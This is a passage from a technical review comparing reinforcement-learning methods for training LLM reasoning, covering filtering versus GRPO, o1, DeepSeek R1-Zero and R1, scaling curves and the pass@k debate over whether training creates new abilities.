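The frequency of resampling explains part of the pattern, but not why filtering did so well for Havrilla and colleagues after only a few rounds. They had about 75 times as many problems as Chaudhry, who used only 100 puzzles. A model trained on so few problems is likely to memorise its solutions much sooner, as seems to have happened with STaR on BIG-Bench Hard. Combining a small problem set with old samples is probably worse than having either alone, and Chaudhry's single-round test had both.

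PPO may also have performed worse than it could have in the earlier study. Havrilla and colleagues found that it was sensitive to many settings and collapsed after about a hundred updates without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also beat plain RAFT by only 0.2 points on Qwen in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. PPO's results may therefore be weak evidence about GRPO, even though both are policy-gradient methods.

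No study in the table separately varied the number of problems, the age of the samples and the use of failures. Chaudhry accepts that the new study's results do not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, because the new study did not include filtering with fresh samples at every step. On the present evidence, GRPO's weights improve modestly on filtering when both methods have plenty of problems and fresh samples. The general update that Shao and colleagues describe covers both methods, and GRPO's main ingredients are much older than o1.

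None of these comparisons used very long chains of thought. Shao and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, Xiong and colleagues to 4,096 and Chaudhry to 4,352. In a much longer solution, one wrong step among many good ones can decide the result, yet both methods give every token in the solution the same sign of feedback. Policy gradients might handle this better because they can compare failures with successes on the same problem. The near-tie on short solutions is only weak evidence for or against that.

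## What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did with the loop

Reasoning models often write solutions several times longer than any in the studies that compared filtering with policy gradients, and training them took far more computation. DeepSeek published most of its recipe for R1, so readers can trace its parts to earlier work. OpenAI published o1's results but very little about how it got them.

### What OpenAI disclosed

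OpenAI called o1's reinforcement learning highly data-efficient but did not say how many problems it used. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) said that the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It did not disclose the learning rule, the source of the reward, the model's size or the amount of computation. The public part of o1's pre-training data included "reasoning data", a term OpenAI did not explain, so o1 may have seen examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

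OpenAI plotted o1's rising AIME accuracy against the computation used for training and for answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so steady gains required multiplying the computation repeatedly, and neither axis shows amounts. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warned that the two scales are probably very different, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Nobody would spend that much on one answer, so the plots can't show which use of computation gives better value.

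Majority voting, an older way to use more computation on an answer, explains little of o1's lead over GPT-4o. With 64 samples per problem, voting raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%. (The 9.3% comes from the announcement's appendix, while the main text gives 12%.) o1 reached 74.4% with one sample and 83.3% with voting. With 1,000 samples and a "learned scoring function" to rank them, it reached 93%. OpenAI therefore had a trained verifier for o1's solutions, but the only use it described was choosing among samples, as Lightman and colleagues had done.

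Selection also mattered in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, but would have scored about 156 if OpenAI had picked the submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Even after this training, the model could find many solutions that it did not produce reliably.

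In the announcement, OpenAI concluded that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought, because it wanted to monitor the chain for signs of manipulation. This narrows down the possible rewards but still allows a reward for correct steps. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article, reported that OpenAI had rewarded the models for desired reasoning steps, which would be process supervision. Neither the announcement nor the system card includes this claim, and the article acknowledges that OpenAI hadn't disclosed details of the training.

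### Tülu 3: a verifiable reward without long reasoning

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for Tülu 3 and named its last stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on example answers and then on preferences between answers. In the last stage, they trained it with PPO on about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a request to write without commas. This stage raised the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH.

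Tülu 3 combined an answer key with a policy gradient, as R1 did two months later, but its gains were small and its solutions stayed at an ordinary length. That combination is therefore not enough to produce an o1-style model. R1 also used harder problems, a much higher length limit, a far longer training run and a different base model. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

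### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from a base model

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, while R1 went through several further stages. DeepSeek released both in January 2025, and Nature published a version of the paper that September. Science News covered the Nature version in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

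Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. R1-Zero saw no worked solutions between next-token training and reinforcement learning. Its prompt told it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, with no advice on how to reason. Training repeated four steps:

1. The current model writes 16 solutions to each of 512 questions, at temperature 1.
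2. A program gives each solution one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags properly.
3. The program splits the 8,192 solutions at random into 16 batches and makes one GRPO update on each.
4. The updated model writes a new set of solutions.

Over 10,400 updates, the run generated 650 fresh sets of solutions, about 5.3 million solutions in total. No solution was more than 15 updates old when the model trained on it. ReST-EM drew new samples only two or three times in all. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model in GRPO's drift penalty every 400 updates, so the penalty slowed the model's movement away from its starting point but didn't limit how far it could eventually move.

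The correctness check used old methods, an answer key for mathematics and tests for code. Guo and colleagues left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists 80,000 questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. It also describes R1-Zero's training run as 1.6 passes over the data, which would require about 208,000 questions, so the list may not match the set that R1-Zero used. The science questions are multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a random guess is right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Like STaR's reward on CommonsenseQA, this reward therefore credits some lucky guesses.

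During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% at the hardest level, while accuracy at the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

GRPO may not have been essential. In a test on MATH with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of one parameter, but nearly as well after tuning. Guo and colleagues prefer GRPO mainly because it needs less compute. They add that PPO's second network has to predict the final reward from a partial solution, which is difficult when chains of thought are long because the model may later retract what it has written.

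### How the solutions grew

R1-Zero's average solution grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not include a term for length. Guo and colleagues also counted uses of ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold over the run. Longer solutions contain more words of every kind, so this count alone doesn't show that the model spent a larger share of its reasoning on checking.

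The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000. In one solution to an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over the problem from the beginning. These observations don't settle whether reinforcement learning created this behaviour or made an existing one common.

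Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in thinking time solely to the model's own adaptation, "rather than external modifications". But at update 8,200 they raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they report that the change caused an immediate jump in both length and accuracy. The last part of the AIME curve therefore reflects the researchers' decision as well as continued learning. Solutions had been getting longer well before the change, so the higher limit can't account for all of the growth.

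The finished R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem. It solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of them with an average of 711 tokens. Voting over 16 samples barely helped GPT-4o, even though those samples together used more tokens than an average R1 solution. Guo and colleagues explain that separate samples can't build on one another, while a single long chain can go back and correct an earlier mistake.

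DeepSeek-R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large share of mathematics and code. Some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues accept that the base model may have learned from those answers indirectly. The data ended in July 2024, before o1's release, and OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought from users, so the pages are unlikely to have included o1's reasoning.

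### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the table, the Codeforces rating measures skill at competitive programming, and AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's replies on general requests.

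| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| Base model after the cold start | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| Base model after fine-tuning on filtered samples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1, after a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The "cold start" is a small fine-tuning stage that gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. Guo and colleagues used R1-Zero to generate solutions to thousands of prompts and kept the correct, readable ones. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, rewrote these in a conversational style, and people checked the results. The researchers say they added this stage mainly to improve the user experience, and they attribute the vivid first-person style of R1's reasoning largely to their own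 design. R1-Zero's chains of thought are therefore better evidence than R1's of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

The next stage was reinforcement learning with much the same reward as before, plus a bonus for keeping to one language. The researchers set the clipping range ε to 10, far above the 0.2 in the earlier example. With ε at 10, a token with a 2% probability when sampled can rise to 22% before clipping stops the update. They found that a low ε removed many tokens from training and hurt performance, while a high one could make training unstable.

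The next stage is large-scale rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The researchers sampled several solutions per prompt from the model they had just trained and discarded any that were wrong or unreadable. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the answers to some added questions against a reference. They then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the remaining 600,000 or so solutions, together with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. Yuan and colleagues' RFT had also restarted from the pre-trained model. The main differences from RFT were the source of the samples and their length, which averaged about 6,100 tokens for mathematics.

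The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for the model that generated the samples. Filtered fine-tuning thus passed on all the gains from reinforcement learning on this test, and perhaps added a little more. However, the samples came from a model that had already learned to reason at length, so the result doesn't show that filtering alone could have reached this score.

The last stage combined verifiable rewards with rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It lasted 1,700 updates and used the preference rewards only in the final 400. In an earlier test of the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This stage improved performance on general requests much more than on AIME.

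The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. On the 2025 exam, which came out after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. A simple reward and a published learning rule were enough to get close to o1, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI used something similar.

### Distillation

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples from the filtered stage, without reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score.

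The DeepSeek-R1 paper compared distillation with reinforcement learning on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning on its own samples and 72.6% after distillation on R1's samples. Qwen could use reasoning that it had not discovered through its own training. LLaMA-33B had benefited similarly from other models' solutions.

### Kimi k1.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a similar training method for Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. It too relied on checking final answers, without tree search, process rewards or a second network to predict rewards. Its learning rule differed from GRPO but also compared each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. The model reached 77.5% on AIME 2024.

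Moonshot took more care than DeepSeek to exclude lucky guesses. It dropped multiple-choice questions and any question that a model could answer correctly within eight attempts without reasoning. It allowed solutions of up to 128,000 tokens, and saved unfinished ones for the model to continue in the next round so that they didn't hold up training. Both teams got close to o1 at about the same time with simple outcome rewards, although they already knew from o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

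### How much larger the loop became

The table compares the scale of several runs. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Parameters | Problems | Solutions sampled | Solution length | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR on GSM8K (2022) | 6 billion | 7,473 | 1 or 2 per problem in each round | A few lines | – |
| RFT with LLaMA-7B (2023) | 7 billion | 7,473 | 747,000 | A few lines | About 19 |
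| ReST-EM on MATH (2023) | Undisclosed | 7,500 | 240,000 per round | – | – |
| o1 (2024) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| R1-Zero (2025) | 671 billion (37 billion active) | About 80,000 | 5.3 million | Up to 65,536 tokens | 101,000 |
| Goedel-Prover (2025) | 7 billion | Up to 1.78 million | Up to 28 million per round | One formal proof | Up to 384 per round for sampling |
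| ScaleRL, largest 8B run (2025) | 8 billion | About 52,000 | – | Up to 14,336 tokens | 100,000 |

R1-Zero used about 5,000 times as many GPU-hours as RFT with LLaMA-7B. It sampled 7 times as many solutions from a model with 5 times as many active parameters. Together, these differences explain a factor of less than 40. Most of the remaining factor of about 140 is probably due to longer solutions. This calculation is rough, because the GPUs differed and R1-Zero also trained on its failures.

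Goedel-Prover used filtering with many more problems and samples than R1-Zero, so expert iteration had already worked with millions of samples, but not with solutions tens of thousands of tokens long. R1-Zero differed most from the older methods in the length of its reasoning, and next in how often the model wrote new solutions.

DeepSeek used another 41,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and 5,000 to create fine-tuning data. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total for R1-Zero and R1 was $294,000, excluding the base model and earlier experiments. Reinforcement learning was still a small addition to pre-training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the computation for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of that used to pre-train its base model.

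### Scaling curves

That share has grown. Khatri and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that the computation for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. They report a similar jump between two generations of xAI's Grok. OpenAI gave no absolute figure for o1 or o3, so the size of o1's training cannot be calculated from the ratio.

To measure what such increases bring, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They described each run with a curve that rises and then levels off:

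R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 4,000, 52% after 8,000 and 56% after 16,000.

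ScaleRL, a recipe that combines the best of the existing techniques, was run for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The model kept improving as it trained repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 problems, whereas the older filtering methods had levelled off within a few rounds.

Many design choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, changed the speed of learning more than the ceiling. Several others raised the ceiling:

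- Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. The programs that write solutions and those that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision reduces the mismatch.
- Allowing 32,000 tokens per solution instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling.
- A larger model, which had 16 expert networks, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

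The gain from numerical precision is about as large as GRPO's lead over one round of filtering in Chaudhry's experiment, so ordinary engineering can matter as much as the learning rule. Precision mattered much less within the full ScaleRL recipe, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model. ScaleRL's learning rule is mostly REINFORCE with a limit on how much an old sample can count.

Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that do better at a small compute budget fall behind at a large one. So although filtering and policy gradients performed almost equally well in short experiments, they may not over 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues compared only policy-gradient recipes, including DeepSeek's, so nobody knows where filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples would have levelled off.

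The ceiling is an estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to training runs of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and code. One levelled off, while the other kept rising by the same amount each time the computation doubled. Both matched the observed scores well. Accuracy can't rise for ever, but a run may end long before it is clear where accuracy will level off. In these runs, each update also took more computation as the solutions grew longer.

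### Long reasoning from 1,000 examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce long reasoning without running the loop. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected chains of thought for them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

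s1 also controlled how long the model thought. Whenever the model began to finish too early, a program removed the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait", after which the model often checked its work. The model solved two more problems this way, which raised its accuracy to 56.7%. ScaleRL instead cuts off very long solutions during training by inserting a notice that time is up.

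The original Qwen model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed, because 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, no better than the selected 1,000 with the added "Wait". Learning to reason at length seems to take little training once good examples exist.

But the examples came from a reasoning model, which had already learned to produce them during Google's training. Published solutions usually leave out the checking, which is one reason Guo and colleagues started R1-Zero without human solutions. The loop may therefore be useful mainly for discovering useful long reasoning for the first time and then making it more reliable. Making it more reliable still matters, since s1 scored well below the 72.6% that a model of the same size reached with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

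### Which ingredients were new

Most parts of R1's recipe have a precedent from before o1.

| Ingredient | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Reward from answer keys and unit tests | STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023) |
| Policy gradient that compares solutions to the same problem | GRPO (February 2024) |
| Reinforcement learning without prior training on human solutions | Havrilla and colleagues (March 2024) |
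| Fine-tuning a base model on filtered samples from other models | RFT with pooled samples (2023) |
| Growth from short solutions to thousands of tokens | None among the earlier methods |
| Steady gains over thousands of updates on such solutions | None among the earlier methods |

The third row conflicts with a common description of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls the use of "pure reinforcement learning" DeepSeek's major innovation. Havrilla and colleagues had already run PPO on models that had seen no human solutions to the training problems, but only on school problems with short solutions. DeepSeek applied the same idea to a much stronger base model and got a very different result.

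Earlier systems had also spent more computation on each answer. Cobbe and colleagues used verifiers and Anthony and colleagues used tree search, but both needed a separate program to manage the extra work. OpenAI showed with o1 that the model could do this work within one chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning kept making the chain more useful.

Such long solutions also required engineering beyond the published methods. A batch can't finish until its longest solution does, and small numerical errors build up over thousands of tokens. Moonshot's saved solutions address the first problem, and ScaleRL's higher precision addresses the second. OpenAI must have had its own ways of handling both by September 2024, but it has not published them.

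## New abilities, or old ones made reliable

A rise in average accuracy, such as R1-Zero's on AIME, may mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or that it solves the same ones more often. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, can help tell these apart. If the base model matches the trained one given enough attempts, training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already write. If the trained model stays ahead at every k, it has probably learned to solve problems the base model couldn't.

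A base model might solve one problem in 2% of attempts and another in 1%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0, average accuracy on a single attempt climbs from 1.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is about 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama 3.1 8B. Other groups had trained them with GRPO, mainly on GSM8K and MATH. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks, three sets of programming problems and two sets of problems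 with images. Base and trained models got the same prompts, up to 16,384 tokens per solution, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

The trained models led at k = 1, with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

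Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256.

| Training steps | Training problems | New problems from the same collection | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9%, 67.2% | 10.2%, 69.1% | 34.5%, 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1%, 66.3% | 25.1%, 68.3% | 74.4%, 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6%, 65.3% | 27.1%, 66.6% | 75.4%, 96.0% |
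| 450 | 42.5%, 64.3% | 28.3%, 63.9% | 76.3%, 95.4% |

Base models do not always outperform their trained versions at large k. Yue and colleagues compared six policy-gradient methods, and on MATH500 all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256. On the new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six were level with it or just ahead. It is safer to conclude that training raised pass@1 a great deal and pass@256 hardly at all. The choice of method mattered little, since pass@1 on the new problems ranged only from 23.8% to 28.1%.

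The test can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation adds new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning draws on ones the base model already has. To support the claim about reinforcement learning, they showed that the base model gave the RL-trained model's solutions about as much probability per token as it gave the likelier of its own solutions, but they checked only two AIME problems.

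### Lucky guesses, short runs and narrow problem sets

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the correct solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after removing problems that are easy to guess, they found the same for 5 of 6. The pattern also held for programming problems, where a solution rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

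Hand checks can miss errors too. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct answers a question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, and starts again. It eventually reaches the right answer, 73, but only because two arithmetic mistakes cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 where its own figures give 905. Although the sample is good evidence that a base model can notice a failure and try again, it is poor evidence that the model can solve this problem.

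Another objection is that the training was too short. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 updates for R1-Zero. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per training problem instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still won at large k. They left open whether much more training would change the result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the finding as that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

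The choice of training problems also matters. If every sample fails, GRPO learns nothing from the problem, so the problems that most need new reasoning contribute least. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit that Yue and colleagues found to this effect and argues that a curriculum can raise it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same difficulty. It proves that when the reward depends only on the outcome, any method may in the worst case need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on its base model. The worst case may not be typical, and training on problems that gradually get harder is one way to avoid it.

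Pass@k also counts the problems a model solves but ignores how it solves them. A model that can solve a problem by five correct methods can get the same score as one that always repeats a single method. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) therefore warns that even a higher pass@k cannot prove that training preserved what the starting model could do.

### Agents before and after post-training

The evidence for sharpening came almost entirely from mathematics and code, which base models have seen in huge quantities. Tool use over many turns is much rarer in their data, so if post-training (everything after next-token pre-training) creates new abilities anywhere, it should do so there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released, post-trained versions on three benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, with 128 attempts per task. These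 benchmarks check intermediate actions as well as results, so a model is less likely to pass by luck.

The base models again overtook the post-trained ones in most cases. The largest Gemma 4 model gave one of the clearest results, on the shopping tasks of WebShop:

| Result of 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
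| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the 31-billion-parameter model solve a quarter of the tasks on every attempt and fail nearly a third on every attempt. The base model caught up with the post-trained one when each was allowed about three attempts per task. The 4-billion-parameter base model had not caught up by 128 attempts, because a small model has few rare solutions to lose in post-training.

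To summarise such curves, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from extra attempts. They average pass@K − pass@k over all k below K, then divide by the room for improvement, 1 − pass@1. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's value minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 cases.

The tax can be positive even when the trained model solves more at every number of attempts. If a base model's pass rates with one, two and three attempts are 30%, 51% and 66%, and a trained model's are 60%, 68% and 72%, the base model's value is about 0.36 and the trained model's is 0.2, so the tax is positive. The crossing curves are therefore better evidence that a base model can solve more than the count of 36 is.

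The comparison is also a poor model of o1 because Oh and colleagues switched off the post-trained models' long reasoning in the main experiments. The developers had not fully disclosed how they trained these models, but the training probably included fine-tuning on examples and human preferences, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the narrowing. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a simple prompt and a more lenient parser for tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. They did not give the post-trained models the same help because those models performed worse with it.

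Some of the loss seems avoidable. Oh and colleagues trained agents with a sampler that raises the temperature on hard tasks and lowers it on easy ones. These agents were more accurate on single attempts and solved more tasks under repeated sampling than agents trained at a fixed temperature.

*KARL* (2026) found the opposite pattern in agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, its model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often overtook the trained one only beyond k = 16, so this result doesn't rule out the same happening with more attempts.

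### New procedures in a small grammar

The best evidence of discovery comes from an artificial language in which a program can check every step. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on rules such as "b can become dff". The model then had to apply the rules backwards to reduce a long string to a single target symbol. It got a reward of 1 for ending on the right symbol in the required format, even if some of its steps were invalid.

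Each solution could have only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time, so the model had to combine steps. For example, if *ae* shrinks to *c* and *bc* shrinks to *a*, it could rewrite *bae* as *a* in one step, though no training example did this.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, it solved problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. Valid combined steps began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations, so a run of 450 training steps would have missed them. They overtook single steps at around 12,500 iterations.

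Abdulsalam and colleagues also ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same problems, sampling from the model as it trained. Performance improved faster than with GRPO at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. The model trained this way produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. They attribute this to filtering, which discards the failed solutions. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of those two and in five of the six failures. Filtering trains on the correct solution that contains the shortcut. GRPO adds 1.73 for that solution and subtracts 0.58 for each of the five failures, a total of about −1.2, so it makes the shortcut less likely.

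This explanation is incomplete. In the example, the shortcut appears in 75% of all solutions but 50% of the correct ones, so filtering would also make it rarer, though by less. The measured plateau is better evidence than this explanation, and it is the clearest case so far of filtering falling behind in a long run.

The effect carried over to Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO on circuits too long for that method. They tested it on 40 circuits at each of four increasingly difficult levels, and the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid combined step. They also tested the trained model on 9 circuits with a simplification that neither the demonstrations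 nor the training problems had required, and it used the simplification correctly in 7.

There are two reasons for caution. First, these problems are hard mainly because of the token limit, so the base model might solve many of them with a longer procedure if it had more tokens. Training with GRPO produced a new, shorter procedure, but this doesn't show that the answers were out of the base model's reach. Second, a model that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish "never" from "very rarely".

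### When both descriptions are true

If a base model gets each step of a ten-step solution right 30% of the time, it writes the whole solution about once in 170,000 attempts. Even with 1,024 attempts, its chance of getting a full solution is only 0.6%. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the long problem 35% of the time. Training has made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but in any practical test its ability to solve the whole problem is new.

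*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small tasks it can already solve, which lets it build longer solutions that it could not before. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that the question "does reinforcement learning create new abilities?" may have no single answer, because the answer depends on whether the base model has the separate skills and whether it ever combines them.

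This would explain much of the disagreement. On mathematics and code, base models have already seen most of the usual combinations, so training can add few new ones. Factual questions involve even less combining. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), trained models had a clear lead in recalling facts with up to 64 attempts, but the lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Abdulsalam and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately left the combinations in their grammar out of pre-training.

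Earlier fine-tuning can also change the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. Thirty-two attempts are few for testing whether a model has gained new abilities, but the contrast suggests that a model may discover more through reinforcement learning before it has learned a standard way of solving the problems.

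### What the base model brings

In Yue and colleagues' example of the town of 900 people, a base model catches its own mistake. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior systematically and found that Qwen models checked their work and backtracked before any reinforcement learning, while similar Llama models did so much less and also gained less from it. In a related result from the grammar, combined steps appeared reliably only if the pre-training data included several shrinking steps in a row. Data with about as many shrinking steps, but scattered, was not enough.

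Training can quickly make a rare habit common. In the task that Tsilivis and colleagues analysed, each round of STaR doubles the odds of a long solution. At that rate, a habit that starts in one sample in a thousand would appear in more than half after ten rounds. They assume that the pre-training data already contains long solutions, and consider this reasonable for text from the internet.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) show most clearly how little the training itself may need to supply. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single problem, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with 1,209 problems. Many other single problems worked nearly as well. One of the best asks for a wind speed given the pressure on a sail, which requires the cube root of 2,048. The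 answer key gives 12.8, though 12.7 is closer. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 in most of its attempts.

Wang and colleagues then changed the answer key for this problem or removed the reward. The scores are the best each run reached.

| Training on the wind problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
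| Reward for 929725, an answer far from anything the model writes | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |

More than two thirds of the gain was possible without information about which solutions were right. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model could reach did worse than giving no reward. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) similarly reported that random rewards improved some Qwen models but often failed to help models from other families.

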